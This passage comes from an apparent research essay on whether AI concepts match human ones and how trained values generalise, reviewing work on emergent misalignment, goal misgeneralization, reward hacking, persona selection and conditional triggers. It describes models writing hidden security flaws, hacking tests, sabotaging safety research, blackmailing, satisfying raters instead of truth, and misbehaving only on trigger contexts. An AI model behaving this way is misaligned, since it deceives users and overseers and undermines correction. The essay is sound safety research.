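Evidence that neural networks converge with one another is also mixed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks' representations are no more alike. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the measures behind this contrast differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction itself can make the convergence disappear, so the question remains open. Even networks that matched on every distance could have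 different cut-offs, as in the example of the flatmate's diary.

Value-laden concepts may also converge less than physical ones. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition, and suggests that physical concepts rest on attributes people can perceive. One commenter on Wentworth's post finds the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because the human concept of justice probably depends on social instincts with their own evolutionary history. Another points out that American landowners traditionally owned the space above their land without limit. After the invention of the aeroplane, people moved this legal boundary to suit their purposes, because the old one would have let landowners block flights.

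*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker view. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both must swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, evolved a different shape. Similar learners in similar conditions may likewise develop similar concepts, which may then diverge when the conditions change. The post applies this to Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model that has led some people to think training can find a general concept of good. That concept should survive strong optimisation if it is natural, but may not if it only resembles ours under the conditions of the model's training. The post leaves open which is true.

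### Asking first

A cautious system could avoid the danger near a concept's boundary by leaving borderline cases to people. Wentworth expects that a good theory of abstraction would make it straightforward to recognise when a new situation breaks an abstraction. But referring only doubtful cases works only if the system doubts almost every case it would get wrong. If the sales agent referred doubtful messages to a person and this removed 15 of the 20 misleading ones, the message that sold best would still be one of the remaining five, about which the agent is confidently wrong.

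It would be safer to check whichever message the agent was about to send, however confident it was. A person who could recognise the misleading messages would reject at most 20 before reaching an honest one. Misleading messages may be easy to recognise when they are sales pitches but hard when they are ten thousand lines of code.

People also draw different boundaries from one another, as Marti's evidence of many versions of common nouns suggests, but this usually doesn't lead to disaster. One reason is that people seldom search thousands of options for the most profitable one. When they do, as tax advisers may when looking for the cheapest legal arrangement, they also end up at the edges of concepts. People also correct misunderstandings as they talk, and Rane and colleagues recommend building AI systems that can do the same.

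Another protection is that people's mistakes vary. If 1,000 sellers each misjudge a different 2% of messages, most sellers will recognise any particular misleading message as dishonest. If all 1,000 use the same model, it can make the same mistake for all of them. Ordinary human disagreement is therefore more reassuring about a system that has few options and accepts correction than about a powerful optimiser that millions of people use.

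### Knowing a boundary and acting on it

A system can have an accurate concept and still pursue the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned exactly which expressions Hibbard would call smiles. Once powerful enough, it might force people's faces into permanent smiles. Its concept of a smile would be correct, but Hibbard wanted people to be happy.

Language models can now explain why microscopic smiling faces would not make anyone happy. This weakens the claim that a machine trained on human examples would fail to learn the difference between smiling faces and happiness, but it doesn't establish that this knowledge guides what the model does. Similarly, a shop assistant may know what customers mean by a fair price and still charge whatever they will pay.

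In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that any system good enough at predicting people must contain a model of their values, because values affect what people do. The hard part is getting the system to pursue those values. He gave a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would represent human values in a simple form, and a 10% to 20% chance that further training would then make a system act on them. Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, close to his overall estimate of about 10%. These were personal guesses, made before today's assistants existed.

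His argument depends on the errors in training data. Suppose raters label 1,000 messages as deceptive or honest and get 30 wrong. A system could fit the labels by avoiding what people mean by deception, or by avoiding whatever the raters will mark as deceptive. If the 30 errors are random and unpredictable, both policies match 97% of the labels. But if all 30 are deceptive messages that the raters marked as honest because they didn't understand the technical language, avoiding what raters mark matches every label, while avoiding deception still matches only 97%. Training would then favour satisfying the raters, even in a system that represents deception perfectly well.

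Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' habits. He accepts that there may be no such middle ground. He also worries that developers who keep whichever systems seem to behave well will select for the appearance of good behavior.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that older chat models could refuse requests that they represented as harmless. *BACH-V* (2026) also separated understanding from action, by steering a model's internal representations of values. The steering changed the model's judgments and decisions in concrete situations but not its interpretation of the values in the abstract. Because the steering was artificial, this result can't show how often understanding and action separate in ordinary use, but it suggests that a model's account of a value is weak evidence of how it will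 act.

If the sales agent sends a misleading message, researchers could ask it in a separate session what share of people would call the message deceptive. If it predicts that hardly anyone would, but most people do, its boundary for deception is in the wrong place, and more borderline examples might help. If it predicts correctly, it may have failed to apply the concept while writing, or it may have recognized the message as deceptive and sent it anyway because training rewarded sales. Teaching it more about deception would not fix either problem.

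Even if a system has the human concept of deception, clear cases can't determine whether it acts on that concept or on a prediction of what raters will mark, because both policies fit those cases. Correcting the labels on the 30 technical messages would distinguish the two, but adding thousands of obvious lies would not.

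## Whether trained values spread along concept boundaries

The four-premise argument implies a testable prediction. If a system applies its values through its concepts, models whose concepts are less like people's should misapply human values more often in new cases.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, come closest to testing whether trained values spread along concept boundaries. They wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride, and rescuing a swimmer only because she had flirted with the lifeguard. Groups of 20 people each rated the acts from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of acts were.

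The learner was a simple statistical program that took its similarities between the acts from a language model and could not change them. At each step it chose one of ten acts and received people's rating of that act, plus some noise, as a reward. It learned from 25 of the acts for 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Wynn and colleagues repeated this with similarities from 20 language models. They measured how human-like each model's similarities were by rank correlation with people's, and the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

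More human-like similarities generally led to better choices among the unseen acts. The table gives the correlations for six of the ten qualities. A "bad" choice is an act that people rated below 50.

| Quality the program had to learn | Correlation with average rating of chosen acts | Correlation with number of bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 |
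| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Difficulty was the exception. Wynn and colleagues suspect that a shared set of similarities didn't help there because people disagree too much about what is difficult.

A small case shows why similarity matters. Suppose the program knows two acts, each with a score of −2, where 0 is neutral. If the new act has similarity c to each of them, and they have similarity p to each other, one of the learning methods in the paper predicts a score of

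c × (−2 − 2) / (1 + p)

With c and p both at 0.6, the prediction is −1.5. A program that puts c at only 0.2 predicts −0.5 and underestimates how bad the new act is. The same error in p gives −2.0, which is half as far off. Similarities between seen and unseen cases should therefore matter more than similarities among the seen ones, and the results were consistent with this. For morality, the average rating of the chosen acts correlated at 0.77 with how human-like the similarities between seen and unseen acts were, and at 0.50 with how human-like the similarities among seen acts were.

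While they were still learning about morality, programs with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14), although the acts they chose had higher ratings on average. Wynn and colleagues found that these programs chose more acts rated just below the cut-off of 50 and far fewer rated near 0. Human-like similarities seem to have helped the programs avoid terrible choices but not find the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts.

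The researchers also had nine language models from 2024 or earlier play the game directly, reading the acts and rewards as text. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, which left little for a measure of similarity to predict. The correlation between similarity and immoral choices was −0.16. Wynn and colleagues call this significant, but a correlation that small would not be significant across nine models, so they must have counted repeated runs of the same models as separate evidence.

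### The worst place may be the middle

Bringing a model's concepts closer to people's may not always help. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image-recognition networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The three measures of agreement were the correlation between network and human similarities, the correlation between their ranks, and the share of questions such as "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?" that a network and people answered the same way.

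Each network then had to learn new categories of photograph from 1 to 80 examples per category. The five networks most similar to people did best, but the five least similar did better than the five closest to average similarity. The pattern was the same for photographs chosen because they fool most networks. With the first measure of agreement, the most similar networks identified 60% of these photographs correctly, the least similar 31%, and those closest to average 10%.

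Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted a U-shaped relation from information theory. If a teacher and a learner disagree on a share ε of the three-item questions, each answer from the teacher carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. At ε = 0.1, this is 0.53 bits. At 0.5 it is zero, because the teacher's answers tell the learner nothing. At 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because a learner who knows that nearly every answer is the wrong way round can reverse them all.

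This explains the result less well than it appears to, because the theory puts the low point at 50% agreement, the level expected from guessing. The researchers instead looked for a low point at the average network's level of agreement. These levels match only if the average network agrees with people about half the time. Particular network designs may also explain some of the curve. For example, the BEiT family of networks had very low similarity to people but learned well from few examples.

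Similarity explained about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure similarity. None of these networks had to learn a value, but if the same pattern holds for values, a test of how a model groups birds and furniture may be a poor guide to how it will apply *fairness* to new cases.

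### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong goal when two goals fit all its training cases. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to play a video game where it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the network still got past the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

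Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. An agent in *CoinRun* (2023) learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the altered levels, though it received no reward information from them.

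In another of Langosco's experiments, a network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and was then put in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Training had not settled whether colour or shape defined the goal, and the network usually followed colour. The researchers found this out only by watching its behaviour. To test whether a concept predicts a goal, they would have needed to measure beforehand whether the network treated the gem or the red line as more like the yellow line.

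### Insecure code for a security class

Experiments on language models provide evidence that how a system classifies an act can affect what it learns from it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without disclosing it. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. This effect, in which narrow training on bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas, is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of harmful answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

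Betley's team also trained models on the same flawed code, but with the user explicitly asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions.

The request changes what the assistant is doing. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program deceives and endangers them, while giving a flawed example to a teacher who asked for one helps the teacher. If the model had learned only to write a certain kind of code, the two versions should have had similar effects. The difference suggests that it learned something about deception or harm, and that the second act fell outside those concepts because the user had agreed to it.

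A boundary mismatch could therefore do damage during training, because developers choose examples by their own concepts but the model generalises by its own. Suppose the developers of a comedy app include jokes that they consider friendly teasing, while the model represents them as cruelty. They could train it to be cruel without including any example that they would call cruel. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that training on unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also produce broad misalignment. A mismatch may be the cause, since few people would call such a fondness harmful, but nobody has shown that the models classified it as harmful.

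### Fishing trips and other triggers

Later work has made the contrast with the teaching version less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on the teaching version. It behaved well on the standard questions, but when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

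Nadaf found no sign that the teaching request protected Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from 2024, from giving misaligned answers. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the plain insecure code, compared with between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the teaching version. At the first step of training, both versions pushed the model towards misaligned answers, but the plain insecure code pushed slightly harder, by about 7% of the push they had in common. How this model classified the act may therefore have had a small effect.

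Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that misbehaviour can stop at a boundary unrelated to values. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Poisoning a guest is equally harmful with any dish, but the model had learned to misbehave around fish and the sea because these reliably marked the harmful cases in its training data.

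### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking produces a similar pattern. A system hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, such as by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to do this in coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers told models during training that such hacks were acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways.

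*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, using 103 coding problems whose faulty tests it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on ten measures, including whether they would blackmail someone or frame a colleague. When the instructions called cheating acceptable, the models scored about the same as ones that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from this reframing in the models it tested.

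Before the coding tasks, they then tried to make the model evaluate cheating more favourably by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. After this training, the model produced favourable descriptions of reward hacking, arguments for it in debate and higher ratings of its own cheating. Once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The opposite result would be expected if a model's evaluation of an act determined what it learned from the act.

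Part of this increase came from the documents, because the model was already somewhat more misaligned before the coding tasks. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad behaviour even as they changed what the model said about it. Documents can form a new link more easily. For example, after the model read that reward hackers tend to judge acts by their consequences, learning to cheat made it give more reasons based on consequences. The study used one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific collection of documents might have worked better. The result still counts against relying on questionnaires, because asking this model whether cheating was acceptable would have led researchers to expect the opposite of what happened.

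Reframed instructions can also become triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character. An instruction with similar words but the opposite meaning could have the same effect, much as the models in Schröder's study gave similar ratings to shaming the elder and shaving him.

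### A change of character

*Deception* and *reward hacking* may matter in training because of what they imply about whoever does them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn in pretraining to simulate many characters, from historical figures to fictional robots, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Training on an answer to a request makes the model more likely to write as the sort of character who would give that answer.

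The calculation follows the same rule that Rane's team used to infer people's goals from their actions. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 99% chance of being careful. A malicious assistant puts a flaw in half its programs, and a careful one leaves a flaw in 1% of them. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is about 96%. But if the user asked for the flaw, both would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1%. Marks and colleagues compare the difference between these cases to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

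The account also explains a result that involves no wrongdoing. A model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, which fits a nineteenth-century character.

Concept boundaries still matter on this account, because an act is evidence of bad character only if the model associates it with bad characters. This may also explain why the documents about reward hacking failed. They may have taught the model that the assistant approves of cheating without changing the kind of character the model associated with cheating.

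### Nearness to the training data

Li, Dai and their co-authors think harmful training can spread to other questions without a change in the model's character. They trained models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then gave them 822 ordinary questions that could have harmful answers. They measured how far the original model's activation for each question was from its average activation for the training prompts. The closer a question was to that average, the more harmful the answers became after training. The mean rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

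This resembles the prototype account of categories, with the average training prompt as the prototype and misbehaviour fading with distance from it. The distances are measured in the model before the harmful training, so they forecast the misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before the training could predict how aligned a model's later answers would be. However, Li and colleagues reported results from each model's best layer and averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions, so a forecast for a single question at a layer chosen in advance would probably be less accurate. Distance also predicted poorly how answers changed when the researchers only reworded a question.

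The two explanations differ on where misbehaviour should appear. If training had made a model evil in general, it should behave badly even on questions unlike its training data. Li's team compared the trained models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 for the trained models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil character. But the correlations for the four instructed models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was almost the same whether the model was instructed to be evil (−0.66) or trained (−0.65).

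Changing the format of the training data also helps distinguish the explanations. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The similarity explanation predicts that format will matter, whereas under the character explanation it should matter little, since someone who gives dangerous advice has much the same character whether or not the advice is in a program. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but questions and answers made from the same content did. Either explanation can account for this, because questions and answers look more like the test and also show the assistant, rather than someone else, behaving badly.

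Self-descriptions give mixed support to the idea of a single bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some copies that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned systems. The second group may still have changed character, since a character can lie about itself, but researchers can't detect such a change just by asking.

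Experiments on activations favour the character explanation more strongly. Nadaf gave a model the same answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and located the activations that differed. Blocking these during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to a copy without this training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations control only how far bad behaviour spreads. Vetter's team could likewise cause or reverse misalignment by adjusting features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation.

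Both explanations may be partly right. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn conditional characters, which appear only in settings similar to the training data. A conditional character would produce Li's pattern of distances, so that pattern can't rule one out. A better test would vary the character and keep the distance the same. Researchers could train one copy of a model on code with flaws that look like the work of a malicious programmer and another on code with flaws that look like a careless programmer's oversights, then ask both copies questions that are equally far from their training data. If training selects a character, the first copy should become cruel or deceitful and the second merely sloppy. If only distance matters, they should misbehave in the same ways.

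### When the middle of the scale empties

Harmful training may also change the boundaries themselves. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral foundations while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before it was trained on insecure code and 73% of the time afterward. Its repeated answers to the same question also became less consistent. All four models tested, including Qwen3.5 from 2026, showed both effects.

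Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training shifts the assistant towards a darker character and also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Ordinary training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%, so more than half of the increase seen after harmful training was unrelated to harm. Intermediate ratings reveal a blurred boundary. If further training removes them, a boundary measured beforehand may no longer describe the model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast its behaviour from its concepts.

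### The missing test

None of these studies measured how a model's boundary for a value-laden concept differs from people's and then tested whether the difference predicted later misbehaviour. Wynn's team measured how similar acts seemed overall, not which acts count as *fair* or *honest*. Li's team made its predictions from the model's activations, without testing whether people would group the questions the same way. Betley's team changed what kind of act the model performed, but did not first check how the model classified that act.

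Researchers could run the missing test by varying the request for insecure code in small steps. At step 1, the user asks for a working program. At step 3, the user mentions that students will look for mistakes in it, and at step 6 the user asks for a specific flaw. At every step, people and the model would each judge whether supplying flawed code without comment deceives the user. Suppose most people stop calling it deception at step 3, but the model stops only at step 5. The researchers would then train a separate copy of the model on the examples from each step.

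If the model's own concept governs what it learns, the copies trained on steps 3 and 4 should become broadly misaligned, even though most people see no deception in the training data. If misalignment disappears at step 3, the model's verdicts are poor predictors of what it learns. A gradual decline with no sharp drop at either step would suggest that similarity between the requests matters more than the boundary.

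Given the result with the documents about reward hacking, the researchers should record the model's activations at each step as well as its stated verdicts, in case the two indicate different boundaries. They would also need several models with different boundaries, because with only one, a drop at step 5 could be due to something else about the wording of that request.
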